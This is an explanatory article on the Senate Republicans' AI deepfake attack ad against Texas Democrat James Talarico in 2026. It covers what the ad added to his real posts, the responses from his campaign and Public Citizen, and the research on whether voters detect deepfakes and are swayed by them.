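# Reactions to the Senate Republicans' AI deepfake of James Talarico

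## What the ad showed and how Republicans defended it

On March 11, 2026, the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), the campaign arm of Republicans in the US Senate, posted an attack ad against James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Texas. For more than a minute, Talarico seems to smile at the camera and read out his old social media posts, but the committee made the face and voice with artificial intelligence. The ad is a deepfake, which is video, image or audio made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. The posts were real, but the remarks in which the fake Talarico admires them were invented. Talarico's campaign, the consumer group Public Citizen, several academics and some Democrats in Congress objected to the ad, and it became a test case in the argument over whether to ban such videos.

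### The race in March 2026

Talarico was a 36-year-old state representative, seminary student and former middle school teacher whom Time credited with combining progressive politics with open Christian faith. He had become known outside his district through long podcast interviews and constant posting. Just after the primary, Cooper (2026) observed in *Texas has its own Zohran Mamdani* that this habit had left his opponents years of material to search. Talarico had won that primary on March 3, beating US Representative Jasmine Crockett by 53% to 45%, according to Texas Public Radio's *Talarico defeats Crockett in Texas Democratic primary for U.S. Senate* (2026).

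The Republicans had no nominee yet. Bloomberg Government's *Texas Sends Cornyn to Runoff as Talarico Defeats Crockett* (2026) reported that John Cornyn, the sitting senator, had a little over 42% of the Republican vote, less than two points more than Ken Paxton, the state's attorney general. A third candidate took enough votes to deny both a majority, so the two faced a runoff on May 26. The NRSC backed Cornyn, and party leaders were pleading with President Trump to do the same, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate GOP uses James Talarico’s words against him with deepfake attack ad* (2026), the first report of the video. Trump had carried Texas by nearly 14 points, and no Democrat had won a Senate race there since 1988.

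The material in the ad had also circulated before. In 2025, soon after Talarico entered the race, Fox News ran a story about his post calling "radicalized white men" the country's greatest domestic terrorist threat, with a hostile quote from Joanna Rodriguez, the NRSC's communications director. Republicans began circulating the post again when Talarico won the primary. Chris LaCivita, a consultant for a political group supporting Cornyn, suggested that it was "great ad copy", and within days it appeared in the ad.

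### The video, line by line

The fake Talarico stands in front of a Texas flag, in a blazer and open-collared shirt. Each post appears on screen as he reads it, positioned over his mouth, according to The Bulwark's *How to Counter the GOP’s AI Psyops*. A narrator opens with "And now a dramatic reading of James Talarico's most memorable tweets" and closes by saying the reading is over. In between, the fake Talarico reads and comments, while a second voice repeats parts of the text. The table follows the order of the transcript that the NRSC published with the ad. It adds the echo of "pronouns" and the closing scream, which The Bulwark describes but the transcript omits.

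| From the real posts | Added remarks | Second voice and effects |
|---|---|---|
| "Radicalized white men are the greatest domestic terrorist threat in our country" | Before: "Oh I remember this one." After: "So true, so true." | "White men" |
| The Texas Capitol "can be a hostile environment for our trans neighbors"; his office is the first there to put pronouns on its business cards | Before: "Oh I love this one too!" | "Pronouns" |
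| Christians kept citing the Bible in defence of bullying transgender children; he answered that in his faith "God is non-binary" | Before: "Oh this one is touching." | "#txlege", a tag for posts about the Texas legislature |
| "There but for the grace of God go I"; as a white man he is "susceptible to the same radicalization"; "not every young white boy is so lucky" to learn about equality early | After: "Should have been a preacher." | "White boy" |
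| A video brings back memories of "being the only teenage boy" at a Planned Parenthood march in 2004 | Before: "Oh and best for last!" | A scream |

CNN's Daniel Dale reported in *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico as phony videos proliferate* that the ad runs 85 seconds, that the Planned Parenthood post is from 2013, and that the other posts are from 2021. Dale found no evidence that Talarico made the added remarks. PolitiFact (2026) also concluded that the posts are real but the footage of Talarico reading them is fake.

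The added remarks make up about 30 of the roughly 170 words that the fake Talarico speaks, and none of them states a policy. They present how Talarico supposedly feels about the posts today, which the posts themselves, five and thirteen years old, could not show. The real Talarico was less enthusiastic about them. He told The New York Times after the primary that he still held the principles behind his old comments but "probably would have said them differently", as The Texas Tribune (2026) recounted. So the added remarks misstate his attitude more than his position. That is a smaller distortion than inventing a policy for him, but the ad still fabricates a candidate's statement about himself.

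The "dramatic reading" frame makes it harder to tell Talarico's words from the committee's. In this familiar comic form, a performer gives an exaggerated reading of someone else's text, such as a bad review or a politician's tweets, and the audience knows that the sighs and asides are the performer's. Here the performer has Talarico's own face and voice, so the delivery doesn't show which words the committee added. A careful viewer could compare the speech with the text on screen. The narrator's introduction doesn't help, because it mentions only Talarico's tweets.

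Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) described the second voice as a whisper, while The Bulwark described it as a deep, hollow reverb. The voice repeats the words the committee expected to irritate Texas voters. In one place this changes the meaning, because Talarico wrote "radicalized white men" and the voice repeats only "white men", omitting the word that limited his claim.

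The scream at the end is a meme known as "FAHH", which TikTok users in 2025 added to videos of painful falls and other failures. It follows the line about the Planned Parenthood march, which Talarico attended in his early teens. The Bulwark's essay, by a Democratic strategist, interprets the scream as an attempt to make a conviction seem embarrassing. That seems right, since the ad contains no argument against the march and just uses the noise to make it look ridiculous.

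### What the ad left out

The ad omits the opening of Talarico's post about radicalized white men, a list of victims that Fox News quoted in its 2025 story: Black people at a church, Mexican Americans at a store and Asian Americans at a spa. Talarico wrote the post after shootings at three Atlanta spas killed eight people on March 16, 2021. The church and the store are most likely those in Charleston, where a white supremacist murdered nine Black worshippers in 2015, and El Paso, where a gunman targeted Hispanic shoppers in 2019.

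He gave a source in the next post of the thread, linking to a CNN article about a Department of Homeland Security report from Trump's first term, according to The Texas Tribune. The report appears to be the department's *Homeland Threat Assessment* (2020), which said that white supremacist extremists would "remain the most persistent and lethal threat in the Homeland". It counted 16 attacks by domestic violent extremists in 2018 and 2019, which killed 48 people. White supremacists carried out eight of the attacks and killed 39 people. Chad Wolf, then Trump's acting Homeland Security secretary, wrote that he was "particularly concerned" about them, as CNN reported at the time.

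Still, the post was not a faithful summary, because the department sorted attackers by ideology and did not rank them by race or sex. The department's figures support Talarico's claim if "radicalized white men" means men who commit racist murders, but not if it means white men in general. The list of victims and the link both steered readers toward the narrower meaning, but the NRSC cut the list and left out the link.

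The committee also separated two passages from the same thread, one about terrorism and one beginning "There but for the grace of God go I", by putting two posts about transgender people between them. In the second passage, Talarico says online propaganda might have drawn him in too, and he credits an early education in equality and inclusion for his escape. He was arguing for a bill to teach those subjects in Texas schools, which many Texans would have opposed on its merits. In the ad, the fake Talarico calls himself susceptible to "the same radicalization" just after talking about a non-binary God, so viewers can't tell what "the same" refers to.

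Context does less to soften the line about God. The post recounts Talarico's 2021 speech on the Texas House floor against a bill that would have required school athletes to play on teams matching their biological sex. He argued from Genesis that God is "both masculine and feminine, and everything in between". He later said he had meant to be a little provocative and that his point was that "God is beyond gender". But he meant the line and has defended it since, so a voter who finds it offensive has not misunderstood him. The posts about pronouns and the Planned Parenthood march also mean roughly the same thing in the ad as they did when he wrote them.

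The committee cited no post for its charge that Talarico advocates open borders. Samantha Cantrell, an NRSC press secretary, wrote in the release that voters would reject his "extreme statements praising transgenderism, twisting Christian beliefs, and advocating for open borders", but the transcript doesn't mention the border. Talarico often says the border should be like a front porch, with a welcome mat out front "and a lock on the door". Cooper noted that conservatives had also been sharing a clip of that line that cut off before he mentioned the lock.

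### The committee's defence

The NRSC answered all criticism by saying that Talarico had written the posts. In its release, the committee said the video used AI "to visualize Talarico reading his own words" and "includes an AI disclaimer". The disclaimer was small, mostly faint text in a bottom corner of the screen. A source familiar with the committee's thinking told Dale that AI was a "consistently effective" way to highlight what opponents had said, and that the committee had kept within legal and ethical limits. "These are Talarico's real words," the source said, and "all we have done is visualize them for voters using a modern tool". The source had no comment on the added remarks.

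The committee had used this defence five months earlier for a different video. On October 17, 2025, during a government shutdown, it posted a 30-second ad in which a fake Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, grins and repeats "Every day gets better for us". Schumer had said those words to the news site Punchbowl News, which published them only as text. NPR's *A GOP attack ad deepfakes Chuck Schumer with AI* (2025) showed that the rest of the quotation was about how Democrats had prepared for a fight over health care. The NRSC also described that ad as "visualizing" a comment and noted its AI disclaimer. "These are Chuck Schumer's own words," Rodriguez told NPR. She replied "Adapt & win or pearl clutch & lose" on X when commentators objected, including reporters at right-leaning publications.

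The defence fitted the words of the Schumer ad fairly well. The fake Schumer repeats six words, all of which the real Schumer had said. The ad left out their context and invented the delivery, most notably a wide grin in close-up at the end, which the Associated Press put down to "artistic license". In March the committee reused the defence almost unchanged for a video whose script it had partly written. The claim that "all we have done is visualize them" is untrue of that video, as the NRSC's own transcript shows.

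The committee also did not need a deepfake to show voters the posts. Hany Farid, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley who studies manipulated media, had made this point about the Schumer ad, saying the NRSC could have shown a picture of the senator with the quotation over it, as campaigns often do. The Talarico ad already shows the posts on screen. AI supplied the voice, the pleased expression and the added remarks, and the defence does not cover those remarks.

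The NRSC could have defended the ad as satire. Paxton's campaign had used that label for its faked footage of Cornyn dancing with Crockett, describing the AI material as "satire that does not represent real events". The meme scream and the hammy asides would have supported this defence. In public statements, the NRSC's spokespeople instead argued that the ad was accurate, which was the defence the added remarks undermined most. Their choice still makes some sense, because voters have less reason to hold the posts against the candidate if the ad is presented as a joke.

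The committee had practical reasons to keep making AI ads despite criticism. Republicans told Axios, for *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026), that such ads are cheaper and easier to make than conventional ones, and by April the NRSC had produced more than half a dozen aimed at Democrats. Complaints also draw viewers. NOTUS reported that the committee's earlier AI ads had drawn a few thousand views each, while the Schumer deepfake had almost 500,000 on X by the afternoon of the day it appeared. View counts don't show that an ad persuaded anyone, but attention may have been most of what the committee wanted from a digital ad posted eight months before an election.

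Rodriguez attacked Democrats when she commented on the Talarico ad. She told Dale they were "panicking after hearing James Talarico's own words", and in a statement to Reuters later that month, she said they were panicking after "seeing and hearing" them. But Talarico had written these words in posts. Apart from the line about God, which he had also spoken on the House floor, there was no video or audio of him saying them until the NRSC made it. His campaign replied that the Republicans were the ones who were scared.

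## How Talarico's campaign responded

Talarico's campaign responded to the ad through a spokesperson, JT Ennis, who gave reporters statements of a sentence or two, mostly about the campaign. Ennis did not point out the added remarks or discuss the posts. Over the next seven months, other Republicans also made deepfakes of Talarico, and the campaign objected to the use of AI more and more directly. By October, Talarico was raising the issue himself in ads against Ken Paxton.

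### The statements of March

Ennis gave the first version of the campaign's statement to the Washington Examiner for its March 11 report. Ennis said Cornyn, Paxton "and the billionaires who prop them up" were scared of Talarico because his campaign was building a movement to "take power back for working people". The statement referred to the ad only in its last sentence, as one of the "stale attacks" with which Republicans hoped "to mislead Texans" while "we are uniting the people of Texas to win in November". Later that week Ennis texted CNN's Dale a statement with almost the same ending, but with "deepfake AI videos" in place of "stale attacks". The version Reuters printed on March 28 was the same except that it left out "AI".

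All three versions accuse Republicans of misleading Texans, but they object to different things. Calling the material "stale" was accurate, since Republicans had been recirculating the posts for a week, but it partly conceded that the posts were real, and a post isn't misleading just because it is old. The complaint about deepfakes was stronger because it concerned something the NRSC had fabricated. Ennis may have changed the wording for that reason, or simply to fit the story, since Dale and Reuters were both writing about deepfakes across the midterms.

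In the message to CNN, Ennis also wrongly accused the candidates in the Republican primary of making the videos. The NRSC, which was backing Cornyn against Paxton, had made this one. Both men's campaigns had used AI in attack ads by then, but against their own rivals. Cornyn's campaign had shown Wesley Hunt, the third Republican in the primary, holding a Pomeranian as a "show dog", and had put a fake Paxton in a convertible with "Mistress #1" and "Mistress #2".

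The campaign declined an interview with The Texas Tribune, would not answer its questions, and pointed the paper to Talarico's victory speech from the week before. In that speech, he had presented his campaign as a fight against a "broken system" and the powerful people behind it, and had predicted that they would "throw everything they have at us". A supporter who remembered the speech could take the ad as proof that he was right, but the speech did not help voters who had just watched the ad and wondered whether Talarico had really said all that.

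The campaign could be specific when it had a good answer. That same week, the New York Post reported that Talarico's state House campaign had donated $2,500 in 2020 to an Austin group that wanted to move police funding into social programs. Ennis replied that Talarico "does not support defunding the police" and had consistently voted to fund them, and the Tribune found several such votes. The ad was harder to rebut. Ennis could have said that Talarico never spoke the words "So true, so true", but the obvious next question would have been whether he thought the post was true.

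Talarico addressed that question himself in interviews about the posts rather than the ad. He told The New York Times that he would have phrased some things differently but stood by his principles, including that "racism is immoral and wrong" and that "trans people deserve dignity and equality". He said both came from his faith. He had been less apologetic in February, when he defended the line about God by quoting Paul's letter to the Galatians and told the Tribune that anyone who had a problem with it "should take it up with the Apostle Paul".

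Talarico gave more ground once Paxton had won the runoff, moving from wishing he had put something differently to saying he regretted it. CBS News' *James Talarico responds to GOP attacks over past remark* (2026) carried an interview on May 27, the day after the vote, in which he said, "There are some statements that I've made that I certainly regret." According to the Washington Examiner's *The GOP’s ‘low-T’ strategy against Talarico in Texas*, he added that he had sometimes "missed the mark", but that Paxton was "intentionally clipping my cringy comments to distract from his career of corruption". He didn't say in that answer which statements he regretted, so it is unclear whether any of them were in the ad.

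### "I approve this message"

Talarico gave a much livelier reply that March to a different Senate Republican post, a real video of him preaching in a Texas church. The Republicans' X account had put a flashing red light emoji above a quotation from the sermon. The quotation began "Christ is the immigrant deported without due process" and went on to mention the pensioner who loses Social Security and the protester whom plainclothes officers seize. Talarico reposted it with the words "I approve this message", the phrase candidates use to endorse their own commercials.

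AlterNet's *GOP attack on Texas Democrat collapses* dates the exchange only to "Tuesday", which was probably March 10, the day before the ad appeared. The article treats the primary of Tuesday, March 3 as over, and its list of Republican attacks that had gone wrong does not include the deepfake, which would be an odd omission if the exchange had happened a week later. Whatever the date, Talarico was answering footage of a sermon he had actually given.

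The same joke about the ad would have backfired. Talarico could approve the sermon because he had chosen every word of it and still wanted people to hear it. Approving the ad would have meant endorsing the added remarks as well as the posts, some of which he was telling interviewers he would now write differently.

AlterNet took the exchange as a sign that Republican attacks on Talarico were generally failing. One witty repost is weak evidence for that, but the article's other example is stronger. In February, Stephen Colbert's late-night show left an interview with Talarico off the air and put it on YouTube, where it drew more than nine million views, and the campaign raised over $2.5 million within 24 hours. The campaign responded forcefully that time, accusing Republicans of trying to control "what we watch, what we say, and what we read". But it was drawing attention to an interview in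 which Talarico spoke for himself, while anyone who looked up the NRSC's ad would find the NRSC's version of him.

### Whether to answer at all

Egan and Stein (2026), in *The Era of Deepfakes Is Giving Democrats Heartache*, described the choice Talarico's campaign faced in June, when the conservative group Citizens for Sanity released new AI videos. The campaign could condemn the videos or threaten to sue, but it would risk the Streisand effect, in which trying to suppress something draws more attention to it. Or it could stay quiet and hope that voters would miss or dismiss the videos, but then anyone who believed them would hear nothing to the contrary.

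The NRSC had reason to be comfortable with either choice. Dale wrote that the committee, like others, saw little downside to deepfakes because outrage and news coverage also bring more attention to an ad and its messages. His own article did this, as did every other article that quoted the posts to explain the controversy. In *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026), Zelly Martin, who teaches communication at the University of Tampa, said that candidates who spend time on false narratives have less time for their own message.

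Still, a campaign has many options between suing and staying silent. A reply adds to an ad's audience mainly when it reaches people who haven't seen the ad, so where the campaign replies matters. Ennis gave the March statements to reporters who were already writing about the ad, and repeated none of its content, so the statements can't have spread the ad much further. They also can't have done much to correct it, because readers would not learn from them that the NRSC had written some of Talarico's lines.

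Other Democrats said less. A spokesperson for Senator Jon Ossoff's campaign in Georgia declined to comment to Reuters on a Republican opponent's deepfake, in which Ossoff seems to say that he has only seen a farm on Instagram. Days after that video ran, however, his campaign promised The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that it would not use misleading deepfakes itself. A spokesperson for Governor Abigail Spanberger of Virginia also declined to discuss a local Republican committee's AI videos of her. Weigel (2026) observed in *As Republicans embrace AI in campaigning, Democrats bet on a backlash* that by April, Democrats had largely stopped complaining about the NRSC's videos. They hoped instead that voters who feared AI would turn against the party that used it most.

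### The June videos

The Citizens for Sanity videos made it harder for the campaign to stay silent. The group released six in several days and said it was spending a six-figure sum to promote the best known of them, in which a fake Talarico wears a dress like Julie Andrews's in *The Sound of Music* and sings about "changing the gender of all your offspring" to the tune of "My Favorite Things". In another, he is a dishevelled street preacher with a "God is nonbinary" sign around his neck, and a woman hurries three children past him. A third shows him rolling out a welcome mat at the border for cheering men with tattoos and guns, but leaves out the lock on the door that Talarico always mentions. By June 22, the videos had been shown roughly 1.4 million times on Facebook, according to Tuquero, though that figure doesn't measure how many people saw them. Because the videos were already so widely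 shown, the campaign had less to lose by drawing attention to them.

These videos also contained a claim that Talarico could flatly deny. The NRSC had started from his real posts, but the song attributed to him a position he did not hold. He had said in a June 8 interview that he opposed gender reassignment surgery for minors.

Ennis's statement of June 17 was sharper than the ones in March. Ennis told PolitiFact that Paxton and "special interests in DC" knew they "can't rely on facts", so they were "distorting James Talarico's likeness with AI to fuel their misleading attacks". In March the campaign had contrasted Republicans' use of deepfakes with Talarico's work to unite Texans. Now the deepfakes were the main charge, and Ennis presented them as a sign that the other side had no honest case. The campaign's own message was reduced to a clause about "our movement to take on the broken, corrupt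 political system". Ennis still didn't tell voters what was false in the videos, and again named a candidate first, although an outside group had made them.

### Paxton's deepfake and the October ads

In September, Paxton's campaign released its own deepfake, "King James", in which a fake Talarico rewrites the Bible, beginning with "In the beginning, God was nonbinary". Paxton appears at the end to say he approved the message. Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) noted that the script mixed real remarks with altered ones. Talarico's campaign said in a statement quoted by the San Antonio Current that Paxton and his backers were using deepfakes "to literally put words in James' mouth".

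In CBS News' *James Talarico says Ken Paxton is "lying to the people of Texas"* (2026), Talarico made the same charge in person and added that Paxton was "lying to the people of Texas." He said he would not use AI in his own political ads and that "every ad that we put out is made by human beings." His campaign did not respond to The Advocate's *Ken Paxton’s new anti-trans attack on James Talarico is literally fake* (2026), even though that article was sympathetic to him.

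The complaint about putting words in Talarico's mouth would have been just as true of the NRSC's ad, because of its added remarks. Ennis could have raised this objection, the strongest one to the ad, from the first week, but did not.

In October Talarico began raising the complaint in his advertising. "I don't have to use AI," he says in a video that Raw America (2026), a sympathetic Substack account, shared on October 2, "because the truth about Ken Paxton is bad enough." Another of his October ads used the line "Made by humans, not AI". He had aired only positive and biographical television ads in the primary, according to Birenbaum of The Texas Tribune, so the new ads changed both tone and subject. They also avoided the problem that Egan and Stein had described, because Talarico could bring up the deepfakes without repeating anything in them about God or gender, and each mention led back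 to Paxton's record.

The campaign's reason for waiting until the autumn can only be inferred. Public distrust of AI may have been a factor. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Axios in September that the right and the left both distrusted AI, and that Paxton would probably have done better "just letting the quotes speak for themselves". But Democrats had been counting on that distrust since at least April, and Paxton had been the nominee since May, so neither explains the timing well. The most likely prompt is "King James" itself. Neither the NRSC nor Citizens for Sanity was on the ballot, but Paxton was, and he had approved a deepfake on camera two months before the election. A pledge to use no AI also had little downside for Talarico by then, since he could contrast it with what his opponent had just done.

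## Public Citizen's claim that voters cannot tell the video is fake

Public Citizen, a liberal consumer advocacy group, said on the day the ad appeared that voters would not know it was fake. In *Talarico Deepfake Proves Urgent Need for Federal AI Protections*, the group's co-president, Robert Weissman, argued that voters can't realistically be expected to tell political deepfakes from genuine footage, and said the ad's AI label was all but invisible. He called political deepfakes "a profound threat to our democracy" and this ad "a disgrace", and said the NRSC "should put it down immediately".

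Public Citizen had already asked Congress and the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign finance law, to act against deceptive AI in politics, according to Common Dreams' *'This Should Be Illegal'* (2026). It was also helping state legislators write their own rules. Weissman's claim about voters matters to that campaign because the case for restricting deepfakes would be weaker if people could spot them.

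He treats three claims as one: that viewers can't recognize the fake, that people who are fooled change their opinions, and that those changed opinions harm elections. The evidence is good for the first, mixed for the second and very thin for the third.

### Whether viewers can spot the fake

Farid, the Berkeley specialist in manipulated media, examined the ad for Dale. "The face and voice are very good," he wrote. He noticed "a slight misalignment between audio and video" but otherwise found the video "hyper-realistic", and he didn't think most people would "immediately know it is fake".

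Farid's claim is narrower than Weissman's, because Farid was describing a first impression, while Weissman said voters had no realistic way of finding out. Someone who watched to the end would also have heard the whispering voice and the scream and seen the NRSC's logo, and might have wondered why Talarico would record such a thing for his opponents. Common Dreams overlooked these clues when it reported that nothing except the watermark indicated a fabrication. The clues are weaker than they seem, though, because attack ads often put sound effects over real footage. A viewer could easily conclude that Republicans had edited a real video of Talarico and not suspect that they had generated a fake one.

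A Utah Valley University experiment comes closest to the situation of a voter scrolling past the ad. In *Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security*, Amacher, Banner and colleagues (2026) showed each of 632 Americans one short video about a fictional ballot measure on housing assistance. They did not mention deepfakes until afterwards, when they told participants that the video might be AI-generated and asked whether they thought it was real. Of those who had watched a deepfake, 16.4% identified it, 58.7% thought it was real and the rest were unsure.

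Of all participants, including those who had watched a real video, 19.3% said they had seen a deepfake. People who saw a real video must therefore have called it a deepfake slightly more often than people who saw a fake one. This suggests that the low figure does not just reflect a reluctance to call anything a deepfake, and that the participants as a group were not telling fake videos from real ones. Those who described themselves as extremely familiar with deepfakes did no better than those who were not familiar with them at all. According to KUER's *Think you can spot a deepfake?* (2026), Banner said when the team presented its findings that detection was significantly lower than in the group's study two years before.

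The fakes took little skill to make. TechBuzz News (2026) reported that the team produced them over one weekend on a student's old laptop, using open-source and low-cost software to replace one researcher's face and voice with another's. But the participants had never seen or heard either researcher, while some Texans had listened to hours of Talarico on podcasts. The script was also a plain argument about housing, without self-praise or screaming, so the Utah videos were probably harder to recognize as fake than the NRSC's ad would be for a voter familiar with Talarico.

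People are better at spotting fakes when they know to look for them, although recent software has reduced that advantage. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) asked an estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, to sort silent five-second clips of people speaking into real and fake. The volunteers caught 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes from two existing collections, but only 52.6% of those from seven recent video generators.

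On average, the students could still tell some of the new fakes from real footage. They called 52.6% of the fakes fake, compared with 24% of the real clips. If the fakes had looked exactly like real footage, the students would have caught only about 24% of them, so the paper overstates the result when it calls 52.6% "near chance" and uses the subtitle "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore". The exception was LTX 2.3, a generator released in the same month as the ad. When it animated a still frame of a real person, the students caught 25.2% of its clips, about the same rate at which they called real clips fake. This result is more worrying because a campaign that wants to depict a particular politician also has to start from images of him. However, the test left out sound, so the students could not have caught the kind of mismatch that Farid noticed.

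Other experiments gave results between these extremes. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), participants caught 282 of 390 deepfakes, or 72%, and were as confident in their verdicts on deepfakes as on real videos. The 110 people in *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026) judged 63% of videos correctly at first and 68% after the researchers pointed out their mistakes, but they overestimated their own accuracy by about 12 percentage points. *Is this real?* (Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites accuracy rates from 58% to 89% in earlier work, and one study in which people caught 71% of easy fakes but 25% of very difficult ones. How often voters detect deepfakes depends so much on the video that no single rate applies.

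Whether people can spot a deepfake also depends on what the fake person says. In 2020, Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger asked Americans to pick out the deepfakes among eight news videos. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* reported that 89% correctly flagged a fake Donald Trump announcing his resignation, but only 21% flagged a fake Hillary Clinton making an uncontroversial point about her opponent's tax plan. People seem to consider whether the politician would say such a thing as well as whether the face looks right. Considering the words would not have helped much with the ad, because Talarico had written nearly everything that his likeness reads aloud. A voter who knew his record well would have had less reason to be suspicious.

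Some political operatives disagreed with Weissman, telling Axios in April that most voters can now tell what is real and that deceptive ads could backfire. Axios reported no figures to back this up, and the Utah study two months later did not support their claims. The operatives could reasonably argue that voters see an ad alongside replies, news reports and the name of the account that posted it, while experiments leave these out. A curious voter could have found out within a day that the video was fake. Weissman was probably right about people who watched the ad once on their phones and moved on, but "no realistic way" is too strong for those who looked further.

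### Whether an undetected fake changes opinions

Amacher and Banner's team also asked people how they would vote on the housing measure before and after they watched the video. People who saw a deepfake changed their answers about as much as those who saw the real version. The team concluded that deepfakes had influenced potential voters "just as effectively as real media". KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* (2026) reported the result alongside an account of the Talarico deepfakes.

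The study can't support that much. Amacher and colleagues measured the size of each person's change but ignored its direction, so someone the video drove away from its position counted as much as someone it persuaded. They also didn't include a group that saw no video, which would have shown how much answers drift when people answer the same question twice. Since the real and fake speakers read the same script, the similar results may only mean that an argument about housing works equally well whoever seems to be making it. The study also didn't measure whether the videos changed what people thought of the speaker, which is what an attack ad is meant to do.

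Reuters relied on a different study in March when it reported that deepfake ads "appear to be effective". The study, published in the *Journal of Creative Communications*, found that people struggle to identify deepfakes and that the videos affect their opinions. Momeni's *Artificial Intelligence and Political Deepfakes* (2025) analyzed the comments under a single deepfake of Hillary Clinton on Instagram. This is weak support for a general statement about campaign ads, because comments can show that some viewers took a video seriously, but not what those people thought of Clinton beforehand, or anything about the viewers who didn't comment, who are usually the great majority.

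A more useful question for judging the NRSC's ad is whether a deepfake does more damage than the same material in another form, since the committee could have published Talarico's posts as text. Here the experiments conflict:

- Barari, Lucas and Munger put an invented scandal about Elizabeth Warren into a simulated Facebook feed. Their two experiments had 5,724 participants in all. The scandal deceived 42% of people as a deepfake video, 44% as audio and 42% as text, according to WashU. The video did not make people feel significantly worse about Warren than an ordinary attack ad did.
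- In *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025), homemade deepfakes of fabricated political scandals gave some of the 443 participants false memories and in some cases cut reported voting intention by up to 20%. But the videos did not consistently do better than simple text.
- Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, found the opposite with 2,085 participants. Fake videos suggesting a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal did substantial damage to reputations, and text-only fakes did not.

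*Can deepfakes manipulate us?* (Ching, Twomey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 22 studies published up to April 2024 and found the same disagreement. Only six compared deepfakes with misinformation in another form. Two found that people rated the deepfakes as more credible and vivid, while the other four found no advantage in credibility or in creating false memories. It concluded that there was not enough evidence for the common claim that deepfakes are unusually potent. Video generators have improved a great deal since those experiments, so the results may understate the effects of current deepfakes.

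Unlike the ad, all of these experiments also used scandals that the researchers had invented. The NRSC's defenders could fairly reply to Weissman that the posts were real, and that a voter who disliked Talarico after hearing them was mostly reacting to the truth. A viewer who believed the video was real would be wrong mostly about Talarico's manner and his current attitude to the posts.

Farid told Dale that even if the posts are genuine, "seeing the candidate read them lands differently", and he thought one could reasonably call that deceptive. This seems right. A voter who reads a post from 2021 can suppose that the candidate has since reconsidered it, as Talarico had to some extent, but a video of him beaming at it in 2026 suggests that he hasn't. Still, Farid was offering a judgment, and the size of the difference is unknown. To measure it, researchers would have to show one group of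 voters the posts as text, another a deepfake of him only reading them, and a third the ad with its added remarks. None of the experiments described here did this.

Mixing real and invented material may have helped the committee. *Distorting the truth versus blatant lies* (2024), an experiment with 1,187 people in the United States and the Netherlands, tested deepfakes attacking a prominent Democrat. People found a deepfake with a plausible message much more credible than implausible ones, but the implausible ones did more damage to the politician. A campaign that invents quotations therefore has to choose between being believed and being shocking. The NRSC largely avoided this choice because Talarico had really written that "God is non-binary". Anyone who checked the quotation would find it, and might then trust the rest of the video.

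### When viewers know it is a fake

Weissman assumes that the danger lies in voters not knowing the video is fake. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, told Axios in September that a fake may affect people even when they recognize it. If they see a public figure "saying something bad or doing something bad", she said, they might still have negative emotions about that person.

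Michael Hameleers of the University of Amsterdam and three colleagues had found something very similar. They showed more than 3,000 people in the United States and the Netherlands either a genuine political speech or a deepfake. In the American version, a fake Nancy Pelosi seemed to sympathize with the rioters who broke into the Capitol. Participants found the deepfakes far less believable than the real speeches, but still thought less of the politicians afterwards (Petrova, 2026, *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*). The drop was largest among people who had liked the politician beforehand. Fact-checks made people doubt the videos even more but did not repair the reputations, although Dan found that journalists' fact-checks did reduce the harm.

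Other research supports this. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) found that about half of the people who accepted a warning that a video was fake still relied on it to judge the speaker guilty. An experiment described in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Lessons learned* used deepfakes to correct false beliefs about wind energy. All three videos worked, although nearly 80% of participants recognized the one they saw as a fake.

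These results partly support Public Citizen. They make deepfakes look more harmful, since even an alert voter may come away with a worse impression of the target. But they weaken the reason Weissman gave, because if a fake can hurt a politician without deceiving anyone, helping voters recognize it won't remove the harm. Cartoons and impersonations can also leave a bad feeling about a politician, and few people would call them a profound threat to democracy. O'Connor's point therefore better explains why the ad might work than why it was wrong. The objection that the ad deceived people about Talarico still depends on viewers taking some of it as real.

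### From opinions to elections

There is little evidence that deepfakes change elections. Ching and colleagues found no studies of how people actually voted after seeing one, and none of the 22 studies they reviewed measured effects beyond the period immediately after viewing. Hameleers and colleagues followed people for several days, and the damage to the politicians had mostly faded by the end of the week. The NRSC posted its ad almost eight months before the election. A second viewing deepened the harm among the Americans in that experiment, so a campaign that kept showing a deepfake until November might hurt its opponent more than one that posted it once in March. That is a guess, however, and the participants weren't living through a campaign in which the other side was also advertising.

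Public Citizen's own study of the question found a "likely significant impact" on future elections. The study drew on the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database, which researchers at Purdue University maintain. A list of incidents can show how often people make deepfakes and of whom, but not whether anyone voted differently, so the finding is more a forecast than a measurement. *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes*, a Tech Policy Press article by other researchers about their working paper using the same database, reports that most political deepfakes are not meant to mislead viewers. Many are absurd jokes, and many others try to make a politician look good. Weissman's description fits the Talarico ad much better than political deepfakes as a whole.

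The NRSC's earlier deepfake of Chuck Schumer did not turn the country against his party. The Bulwark pointed out that in an NBC News poll a week later, 52% of voters blamed Trump and congressional Republicans for the government shutdown. This is only limited evidence about the effect of deepfakes, because one online video was unlikely to shift national opinion, and the poll could easily miss a small effect among those who had seen it.

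Deepfakes could also harm elections without changing anyone's opinion of the candidate they depict. Nate Persily, who co-directs an AI initiative at Stanford Law School, told Axios that he was more worried about bad actors dismissing real footage as fake than about people being duped. Daniel Schiff, a Purdue professor who has studied thousands of deepfakes, warned Reuters that misleading political content could further erode voters' trust in institutions.

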